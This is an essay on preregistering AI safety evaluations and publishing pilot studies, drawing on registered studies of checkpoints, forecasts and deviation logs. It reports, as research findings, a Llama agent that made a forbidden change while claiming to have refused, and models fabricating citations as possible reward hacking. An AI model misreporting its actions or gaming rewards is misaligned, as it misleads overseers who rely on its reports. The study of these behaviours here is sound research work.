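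Most of these cases come from the 14 models tested before registration. Thomas and colleagues deposited their plan for the fully registered part on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier figures, but with only seven cases, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate extends from about 42% to nearly 100%.

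Across all usable results in the study, about 12% of configurations gave a false effect on the reviews and about 24% on the diaries. If success on one model had no bearing on the next, the protocol would block about 88% of hacks on the reviews and 76% on the diaries. The observed blocking rates are lower, clearly so for the reviews, so hacks carry over to some extent. Many of the diary hacks were probably chance results. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached the 59% that a significance test would require.

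The protocol is still useful because it gives the researcher one attempt instead of eleven. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not have the same effect, since four of the six models released after registration could be hacked with at least one configuration. But a dishonest researcher who follows the protocol still gets the false result about one time in four.

The idea needs some adjustment for checkpoint studies, because they measure the checkpoint itself and changing it changes the question. In this protocol, the model is an instrument that a researcher can swap without changing the question. A developer can register a safety comparison before RL training ends, when the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet. An outside team can register a prediction about the next release in a model family. Both should follow the template from Thomas and colleagues in writing eligibility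 rules precise enough that a stranger could decide whether a new model qualifies.

### Amendments and deviations

Almost every study departs from its plan somewhere. Van Miltenburg and colleagues consider this acceptable if the final report describes the changes and the reasons for them. Readers also need to know what the team had seen when it made each change and how much the change affected the result.

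*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of models that adapt to the user's variety of a language, reports one deviation and its effect on the results. The plan was to calculate intervals by resampling requests within each type of task, but the team resampled all requests together. When it also ran the registered version, all ten adjusted contrasts stayed above zero and the intervals were 0.93 to 1.02 times as wide. The deviation log in *IatroBench* is less reassuring. That benchmark scored empty outputs from GPT-5.2 as harmful omissions, although the registration excluded them. Under the registered rule, GPT-5.2 is the only one of six models that misses the threshold (p = 0.08).

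A plan can specify in advance which changes are harmless. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four registered studies of the software around a language model, allows a change without a new registration only if it does not affect the requests, parsing, scoring or order of calls. The team must also write a note and complete a dry run that reproduces the recorded hashes. The team disclosed that it once waived a stopping rule, when a check on a model's thinking mode halted a run.

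OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 had more serious changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the replies to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. They registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March, before the release. Their primary hypothesis was that these forecasts would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, and their secondary hypothesis was that the same forecasts would beat those based on prompts chosen for having caused misbehaviour before.

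After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It did not change the categories, hypotheses, scoring or tests, and nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the rival forecasts: a programming error and a rate of 74 cases per 100,000 replies that should have been 267.7. Correcting the errors strengthened these forecasts in both comparisons.

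| Version | Had the team seen the outcomes? | p value, against "no change" | p value, against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | No, and the model was not yet released | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | No, but the model was in use | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | Yes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version supports the primary hypothesis, so that conclusion doesn't depend on when the team made its changes. The secondary hypothesis is harder to judge. The April test was blind, but it compared the simulation with a rival that a programming error had weakened. The corrected test is fairer but no longer blind, and Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat it as confirmatory even though its p value is below 0.05. The team can still report promising evidence for the secondary hypothesis, to be tested again on a later release, and that its audit found no new kind of misbehaviour above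 about three cases per 100,000. The audit finding did not depend on the corrected forecasts, but it assumes that the audit catches every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

The April forecasts also had weaker protection than the March ones. No conversations with the released model existed in March, but some did in April, and outsiders have to take the team's word that nobody had examined the relevant ones.

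Marincat's broken embargo raises the same issue. The software stopped during compilation because a file with an outdated factor of two listed 1,224 test cases, while the evaluation had produced 2,448. Marincat had already seen summaries of the results when it corrected the file, and it started the verdict program 33 seconds later. The correction was therefore not blind, but the frozen specification determines the right number regardless of how any system performed, and the number affected only a consistency check.

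The lapse does little to weaken the main result. Marincat tested whether systems learn better when each part can read only its own share of the evidence. The plan required an accuracy gain of at least 0.20 in at least 11 of 12 matched pairs, and all 12 exceeded that gain. The smallest gains were 0.71 on one set of problems and 0.39 on the other. The sixty runs, the use of final checkpoints and the thresholds were all fixed in advance, so early knowledge could have done little to produce gains that large. The study can claim to have met its registered criteria, but not to have met them blind. The lapse would have been much more damaging if the gains had been close to the threshold.

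A full rehearsal on invented results would probably have revealed the wrong number of test cases before the freeze. It might also have exposed the programming error in the GPT-5.4 study. The hypothetical team's procedure therefore starts with such a rehearsal.

### Is registration slow, rigid and no proof of quality?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that in their experience registration adds little work, since researchers have to make most of the decisions anyway and can reuse the text in their paper. The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues worries about reviewers' time, but that applies to plans that are peer reviewed before the study, and depositing a file with a registry needs no reviewer. Peer review of the plan also helps, because reviewers can catch a flaw before the team pays for the data, and a journal can promise to publish the result whatever it is.

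The study may take much longer than the registration. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a post on lessons from a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. The trial had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore proposes thorough trials about twice a year, to check the quick tests that developers run on every model.

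A checkpoint comparison avoids most of this delay because there are no participants to recruit. The hypothetical team's 4,000 responses and 20,000 judge calls are a small job by comparison. The slowest part is probably the human labelling needed to measure the judge's errors. If the team finishes the labelling on earlier checkpoints, it only has to check that the error rates still hold for each new release.

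The objection that registration is too rigid is stronger. The statisticians Gelman and Loken, quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Safety researchers have the same experience, since many failures surprise the people who find them. Søgaard and colleagues fear that if registration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer students away from exploratory work. They also describe two researchers who expect the same method to win. One sees that another method is better and reports that, while the other keeps looking for datasets until the favoured method wins. Punishing any change of hypothesis would encourage researchers to behave like the second.

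Their answer is to let researchers reclassify a study as exploratory. This suits the staged design, where a surprising result becomes the hypothesis for the next set of prompts. Khurdi had to reclassify a favoured finding in this way. One Llama model made a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused in 12 of 16 runs, and Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general do this. Of the two held-out models used to test the claim, one did it in none of its 12 damaging runs and the other in one of four. Under the registered rule, Khurdi therefore had to reduce the claim to an observation about one model family.

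Registration does not prove that a protocol is good. A team can freeze a bad judge, a biased set of prompts or a threshold that no instrument could meet, as Zhu and Zhang did in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that plans leave gaps and that nothing stops a fraudulent team from "preregistering" a study it has already run. Søgaard and colleagues add that researchers can explore first and register only the hypotheses that look likely to succeed, which could worsen publication bias. They also found little research on whether registration increases trust in science.

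These objections limit what a registration shows, but it is still useful. In the cases above, comparing the plan with the report exposed the ambiguous miss rate, the empty outputs and the changed forecasts.

### When a shorter sequence is enough

METR's post makes its proposal only for releases that a developer can, to a meaningful degree, reverse. If a model runs on the developer's own servers and a later study finds a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The same distinction is a reasonable guide to how much of the staged design a team needs:

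| Situation | Defensible sequence |
|---|---|
| Choosing between internal checkpoints for further training | One exploratory run, without a public claim |
| Routine release of a hosted model, with a judge and prompt source that the team has already tested | Smoke test and confirmatory run, using discordance from earlier releases |
| Urgent release of a hosted model with a new judge | Smoke test and registered pilot, followed by the confirmatory run after release |
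| Release of open weights, or a public claim that one model is safer than another | All three stages |

In the second case, the team can skip the pilot because it already has the numbers a pilot would provide. It should still plan for the upper end of the discordance it has seen, since a new training recipe may change more responses than the last one did.

A team doesn't need this sequence of stages to show that a model can do something dangerous. One verified response with working instructions for a weapon is enough, and the team should report it to the developer at once. The stages are for claims about rates and differences, which a handful of examples can't settle. For a confirmatory claim of that kind, even the shortest sequence needs a dated plan and prompts the team has not used before.

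## When a pilot outcome can be published, and as what

In its open pilot, the hypothetical team found that RL's unsafe rate was 6 points higher than SFT's, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 12.7 points. The team could publish this now, hold it back until the main study is finished, or never mention it. The choice involves three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Should outsiders learn that the pilot took place and what it found?
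- Is the result informative, meaning that it rules out an answer somebody might reasonably have believed?
- Is it confirmatory rather than exploratory?

Whether a study is confirmatory is a separate question from whether it is informative. Zhu and Zhang published a project whose measurements were too unstable to test its hypothesis, so readers learned a lot about the instruments but nothing about the hypothesis. A registered confirmatory study can still be uninformative if it is too small. The pilot's 6-point difference is not confirmatory and is weak evidence about which checkpoint is safer, but the pilot did produce a usable estimate of discordance.

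Disclosure of a pilot shouldn't depend on the other two answers, because a team that reports only the pilots it considers informative will usually choose those with striking results.

### What selective publication does to small studies

Suppose 20 teams each compare two equally safe checkpoints on 100 prompts, and the two checkpoints' responses get different labels on 12% of the prompts. About one team will see the unsafe rate rise by at least 6 points, and rises that large will average 7 points. If only that team publishes, readers see one alarming study and don't learn about the other 19. If all 20 publish, readers can average the results, and the average will probably be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.8 points.

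Publication bias, as Cambridge University Press' *Registered Reports* describes it, is the practice of publishing only significant results. According to Chambers and Tzavella (2021), researchers have an incentive to do this because running several small studies and reporting the most persuasive one is safer for their careers than running one large study that may be inconclusive.

Registered Reports, a publishing format proposed in 2012, removes the incentive by splitting peer review in two. Reviewers first judge the question and the methods, and if the plan is good enough, the journal accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect the data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, the journal can't withdraw this acceptance because of the outcome. It can withdraw it only if quality checks fail, the researchers don't follow their protocol, or the write-up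 has problems that can't be resolved. Over 300 journals have used the format, mostly in psychology, medicine and the life sciences, but also including PeerJ Computer Science.

The hypothetical pilot couldn't be a Registered Report on its own. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* specifies at least 80% power for confirmatory analyses, and the pilot had only about an 18% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. But it also lists pilot results among the contents of the first-stage manuscript, so the team could publish its pilot as part of the plan for the main study.

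BMC Biology's *Registered reports* lets researchers with limited resources set a maximum sample size, but only if an inconclusive result at that size would still be "an important message for the field". A team restricted to SORRY-Bench's 440 requests would have to argue that even an inconclusive result would be informative, because at 12% discordance it would have less than 80% power to detect differences below about 4.6 points.

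### Seven conditions for a publishable pilot

Medicine has a checklist for reporting randomised trials, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), and *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) adapts it for pilot and feasibility trials. In that paper's framework, a pilot runs all or part of a future trial on a smaller scale to find out whether and how that trial should go ahead.

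The first column of this table lists the conditions under which a checkpoint team can publish a pilot's estimates. The other columns show the closest rule in each of the two older frameworks.

| Condition | Registered Reports | CONSORT for pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The team registered the pilot before seeing outcomes | Reviewers assess the plan before anyone observes outcomes | Researchers report the measurements they specified in advance |
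| The pilot passed gates that ignore the direction of the result | Researchers describe "outcome-neutral" criteria | Researchers report any criteria for going ahead, which need not be outcome-neutral |
| The team reports every planned cell | Researchers follow the registered protocol | Researchers give the number analysed for each objective |
| The team leaves out smoke-test data | No specific rule | No specific rule |
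| The team gives estimates with intervals | Researchers follow the approved analysis | Researchers give the uncertainty of every estimate |
| The team lists its deviations | Leaving the protocol can cost a paper its acceptance | Researchers report important changes, with reasons |
| The team claims only what the pilot could show | Researchers write guidelines for interpreting possible results | The interpretation fits the pilot's objectives |

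Registration creates a dated record that a study is a pilot before the team knows which label it would prefer. Without that record, the team could call a small study "our evaluation" if it liked the result and "only a pilot" if it didn't.

The gates test whether the pilot measured anything. BMC Biology's examples of outcome-neutral criteria are positive controls, the absence of floor and ceiling effects, and other checks unrelated to the hypothesis. Under Taylor & Francis's *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report*, reviewers check that such tests are sufficient. In the checkpoint pilot, planted answers serve as positive controls for the judge, and relabelling stored responses checks its consistency. The floor rate shows whether the prompts were hard enough. A limit on the floor rate doesn't depend on which checkpoint did worse, but it isn't completely neutral. Pilots with large differences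 pass a little more easily, because a large difference requires many discordant prompts, which leaves fewer at the floor.

Reporting every planned cell prevents selection by omission. The pilot ran four checkpoints, and reporting only two would let the team choose the pair with the largest gap. The team should publish the unsafe rate for all four, with the number of planned and usable responses for each.

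Neither framework has a specific rule about smoke-test data, so that condition is based on reasoning alone. The team could still change the prompts, settings and judge during the smoke test, so its responses may come from an earlier version of the pipeline.

Eldridge and colleagues also advise against formal hypothesis tests of effectiveness in a pilot, because pilots usually have too little power for them. Following this advice, the team would publish the 6 points with their interval, without saying whether the result is statistically significant.

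These rules apply to a checkpoint pilot by analogy. The extension covers randomised pilots that precede a larger trial, and Eldridge and colleagues suggest only that many of its principles might apply to other pilots. It is also less strict than the staged design, in that researchers report their criteria for going ahead "if applicable", while a staged study always has a gate. But its wider choice of outcomes is worth copying, since it lets researchers proceed, proceed with amendments, or stop after a pilot.

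### Four outcomes and what each supports

The team can decide what it will publish before it knows the result. This table is a recommendation and uses the team's margin of 4 points:

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What the team may claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed instrument | A gate on coverage, the judge or the floor rate fails | How the instrument failed; nothing about which checkpoint is safer | Repair, new registration, new pilot |
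| Wide interval | It includes 0 and reaches 4 points or more in at least one direction | Planning quantities, such as discordance; the direction is unresolved | Main study, with its size based on discordance |
| Narrow interval | It lies wholly between −4 and 4 | An exploratory result that any difference is smaller than 4 points | Main study only if somebody needs a confirmatory claim |
| Apparent difference | It excludes 0 and reaches 4 points or more | A hypothesis worth testing, with a size that is probably too large | Main study on new prompts, with the same margin |

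If the instrument fails, the team should report the failure and leave the difference out of its results. Suppose nine of 200 labels change on repetition when the limit is four. If the team printed a 6-point difference beside that failure, other people would still repeat the difference in their summaries. The team can deposit the labels for anyone who wants to study the judge.

A pilot of 100 prompts will almost never give a narrow interval. At 12% discordance, excluding a 4-point difference takes about 290 prompts even if the estimate is zero. The simple formula for the interval can also be inaccurate when there are few discordant pairs. With two in each direction, it gives −3.9 to 3.9 points, just inside the 4-point margin, while the score interval, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about −5.3 to 5.3. The registration should name the method so that a team that wants to report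 no worsening can't pick the narrower interval afterward.

A pilot this small is likely to exaggerate any difference it appears to find. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, ten produce unsafe responses only at the RL checkpoint and two only at the SFT checkpoint. The difference is 8 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 14.6. If the true difference is 4 points and the checkpoints differ on 12% of prompts, pilots of this size whose interval lies above zero will show a difference of about 8.5 points on average. The team should report this likely exaggeration beside the estimate. If the model is already in use, the team should also tell the developer about the result without waiting for the main study.

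The actual result of 6 points belongs in the row for wide intervals because its interval includes zero and extends far beyond 4. The lower end of the interval is −0.7, so a fall of 4 points or more is unlikely. RL is therefore probably not much safer than SFT, but whether it is less safe remains open.

The team can publish the pilot's outcome as soon as it has frozen the plan for the main study. Publishing earlier would invite reactions to the 6-point difference while the team can still change the judge or the prompts. A team with a blind pilot can publish the discordance, floor rate and costs once the plan is frozen, and reveal the pilot's difference after the main study ends.

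### A registered study across twelve checkpoints

A confirmatory design does not guarantee an informative result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) ran a full registered study across checkpoints to test whether post-training makes language models invent citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A model could hack its reward by inventing citations if training rewarded answers that look well sourced and nobody checked the sources.

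Naboulsi froze 900 questions in law, medicine and other academic fields before querying any model. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real works, and a third had no correct citation. The study used twelve checkpoints, the base model and three later stages from each of three model families. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. The registration contained the hypotheses, the analysis, and a title for each of the four experiments to use if its result was null.

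One registered prediction held up clearly. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained checkpoints, but did not rise overall in base checkpoints. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that reward hacking is the cause, because a model that simply follows instructions would also supply citations on request.

Another failed prediction was that fabrication would rise most steeply over post-training for obscure works. Naboulsi expected this because a model is unlikely to remember the right source for these works and is therefore most likely to invent one. Fabrication on these questions rose from an estimated 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works.

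This null result was hard to interpret. The registered power of 97.5% assumed 23 checkpoints, but Naboulsi ran only 12 for lack of computing resources. That reduced the power for the registered effect to 73%, or 54% at the strictest threshold that the correction for multiple tests could impose. Naboulsi discovered the shortfall after seeing the null and calls the result "uninformative". A reader who saw only "preregistered" and "null" would have given it too much weight.

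Naboulsi then added three checkpoints from the registered list. The rule, fixed before these checkpoints produced any answers, was to stop at 80% power whatever the estimate. With fifteen checkpoints, power rose to 83% and the interaction was again null. The estimated odds ratio per stage was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01). A value above 1 would have supported the prediction. This is much better evidence against the predicted pattern, though power at the strictest threshold was still only 69%.

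Adding checkpoints to a study after a null result gives the hypothesis a second chance, since nobody would have looked for more after a success. A positive result from the larger set would therefore have been weaker evidence. Naboulsi reports both analyses and keeps the one with twelve checkpoints as the registered result.

The registered null title for this experiment, "Citation Fabrication Does Not Cleanly Track Post-Training Stage", was to be used if the rise on the obscure works was less than 10 points. The rise was 51.9 points. Although the main test had failed, Naboulsi refused to use the title, because swapping titles for an unregistered reason would itself be a choice based on the outcome. The refusal was also right because fabrication plainly did track the stage of training. But the registration had no title for a large overall rise without the predicted interaction. A team that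 registers its titles should go through every combination of passed and failed tests.

The study also shows that a pilot result quoted as a finding can have the direction of an effect wrong. An exploratory pilot on one commercial model suggested that asking for a longer answer produced about 2 points more fabrication than asking for citations. In the main study, asking for citations produced more fabrication, by 28.4 points with a correction to the scoring and 12.6 without it.

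The correction was necessary because another pilot result did not hold in the main study. The scoring accepted a citation as real if a database lookup confirmed it. About 4% of these confirmations were wrong in the pilot, below the registered limit of 8%, but eight of 20 were wrong in a hand-checked sample from the main study. Passing a check on one model's output is weak evidence about the output of other models, which is a good reason for a checkpoint pilot to include every checkpoint that the main study will test.

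Naboulsi's list of 14 amendments is a good model for reporting deviations. Each entry gives the date, the change, and the evidence Naboulsi had at the time. The paper describes one hypothesis, about commercial models, as "untested rather than unsupported", because the planned runs never took place. A team evaluating checkpoints needs the same distinction if it drops a checkpoint from its plan.

### Writing the claims before the data

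A claim template is a sentence that a team commits to publishing if a particular outcome occurs. Writing one makes the team decide what would count against its hypothesis. After the exploratory pilot, Naboulsi drafted interpretations for three possible results of the comparison between citations and length, but none of them counted against the hypothesis. Two rounds of critical review caught this. In the final version, a clearly negative difference would defeat the claim that the request for citations drives fabrication.

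*Located but Not Releasable* tests whether changing a small model's internal activity can make it use information about cause and effect that it contains but does not use. The author hashed a sentence for each possible verdict before the data existed. When the complete method failed, the paper had to state that the relevant activity had been found but that the method had not changed the behaviour. For the next experiment, one of the prepared verdicts also ruled out a planned follow-up. The experiment produced that verdict, so the author did not run the follow-up.

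A template fixes what a team will claim about the registered outcome, but the team still has to work out why that outcome occurred. In the first note on the failed method, the author blamed the intervention for disturbing the model without any benefit. Detailed records then showed that a detector meant to switch the intervention on had never done so in 2,400 attempts, so those cases had received no intervention. The author corrected the note and publicly reported the mistake.

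Freezing a template keeps a team from strengthening it later, but the template can also be too broad from the start. The sentence for the last experiment describes a whole family of interventions as limited, though the experiment tested only two ways of constructing such an intervention, in one part of one model. The paper's discussion of limitations is narrower.

The hypothetical team could register this sentence to use if the interval is wide: "On 100 prompts, RL's unsafe rate differed from SFT's by __ points (95% interval __ to __), and this pilot cannot show which checkpoint is safer." The sentence fits a rise or a fall. For the actual result, the team would fill in 6, −0.7 and 12.7, and could add that a fall of 4 points or more is unlikely.

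### A pilot with a doubtful history

Sometimes a pilot meets most of the conditions, but an earlier attempt at it failed. *Bounded Retained History in a Proxy Flow Replay* (Santillana, 2026) tested whether a program that detects network attacks improves if it remembers how earlier connections were related. The first attempt stopped partway, possibly after the final test labels had become accessible, and left no recoverable trained models. Santillana kept the scientific choices unchanged, ran everything again and called the result a "disclosed repeat".

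In the repeat, the program saved its trained models about a minute before it first opened the test labels, which is good evidence about the order of events within that run. Santillana acknowledges that the repeat can't undo the earlier exposure and doesn't describe the test data as untouched. A checkpoint team whose pilot crashes after somebody may have seen the unsafe rates can label its result the same way, but repeating the pilot on new prompts would be better, since the team can usually draw them.

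With the extra information, the program caught fewer of the scanning attacks (43.7% instead of 47.8%) but also raised fewer false alarms (on 3.6% of normal connections instead of 6.7%). Santillana concluded that the pilot did not establish an advantage, and put "A Mixed Predictive Pilot" in the title. Eldridge and colleagues also want "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title, which is often all a reader sees.

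A later experiment on the same data tested a different way of choosing which connections to remember. Santillana wrote the plan before running it but after seeing the pilot, and doesn't call the experiment a confirmation. The new method kept much more of the relevant history on the planned measure, which gave every source of traffic equal weight, but slightly less when every connection had equal weight. The abstract reports both results, but the paper's one-sentence conclusion mentions only the favourable one.

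### Should every valid pilot be published?

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a broader remedy that combines a registry of planned experiments with a venue that accepts null results. Ideally, the two would be linked so that researchers know their results will be published whatever they are. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated systems might one day combine thousands of small results to forecast how a model will behave.

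Scher nevertheless concludes that a registry with a venue for null results "doesn't seem like a very good idea". Readers learn almost nothing from a failed experiment unless somebody competent ran it, so the venue would need reviewers, and the people qualified to review may have better uses for their time. Private work would stay out of the registry, and writing up null results takes effort that few people reward. The registry could also draw attention to dangerous research, or commit a team to publishing a result it should keep private. Scher prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

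Some of these drawbacks are smaller for the pilots described here. The registration already contains the methods, and the gates provide part of the competence check that Scher wants, so the write-up can be a page or two attached to the registry entry. A team can usually publish unsafe rates without the harmful responses behind them. But a developer that evaluates its own unreleased checkpoints still has no obligation to register anything, and its unpublished pilots may be the ones that outsiders most need to see.

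The stronger objection to publishing pilots is that readers will treat them as findings, as has happened in medicine for years. According to *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials*, reports of pilots put too much emphasis on hypothesis tests and often lack clear feasibility objectives. Some studies are called pilots only because they were small, with no clear plan for a larger study. AI safety results also spread quickly, and a claim like "RL made the model 6 points less safe" is easier to repeat than the interval around that estimate.

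On balance, teams should disclose every registered pilot and publish the estimates of every valid one. If they withheld pilots, the striking ones would still get out. A reader who has only the alarming pilot from the earlier example can't know that 19 others found less, however carefully its team words the limitations. To reduce the risk of misreading, a pilot should have "pilot" in its title, give its interval wherever the estimate appears, and link to the registration of the main study. It doesn't need a press release or a leaderboard entry.

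The case for publishing pilots is weaker if teams start running them in place of main studies. Twenty pilots of 100 prompts contain as much data as two studies of 1,000, but they can replace those studies only if they use the same checkpoints, judge and kind of prompts. They rarely will, and then averaging their results won't answer any particular question. Teams should therefore explain why a pilot led to no main study.

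Researchers who withdraw a Registered Report from the journal Collabra: Psychology after acceptance in principle agree that the journal may publish a short summary under the heading "Withdrawn Registrations". If the developer replaces the RL checkpoint before the hypothetical team's main study begins, the team can publish a similar summary in its own registry entry. A few lines would be enough for the pilot's estimates and intervals, the reason for stopping, and a statement that the team did not test the hypothesis.
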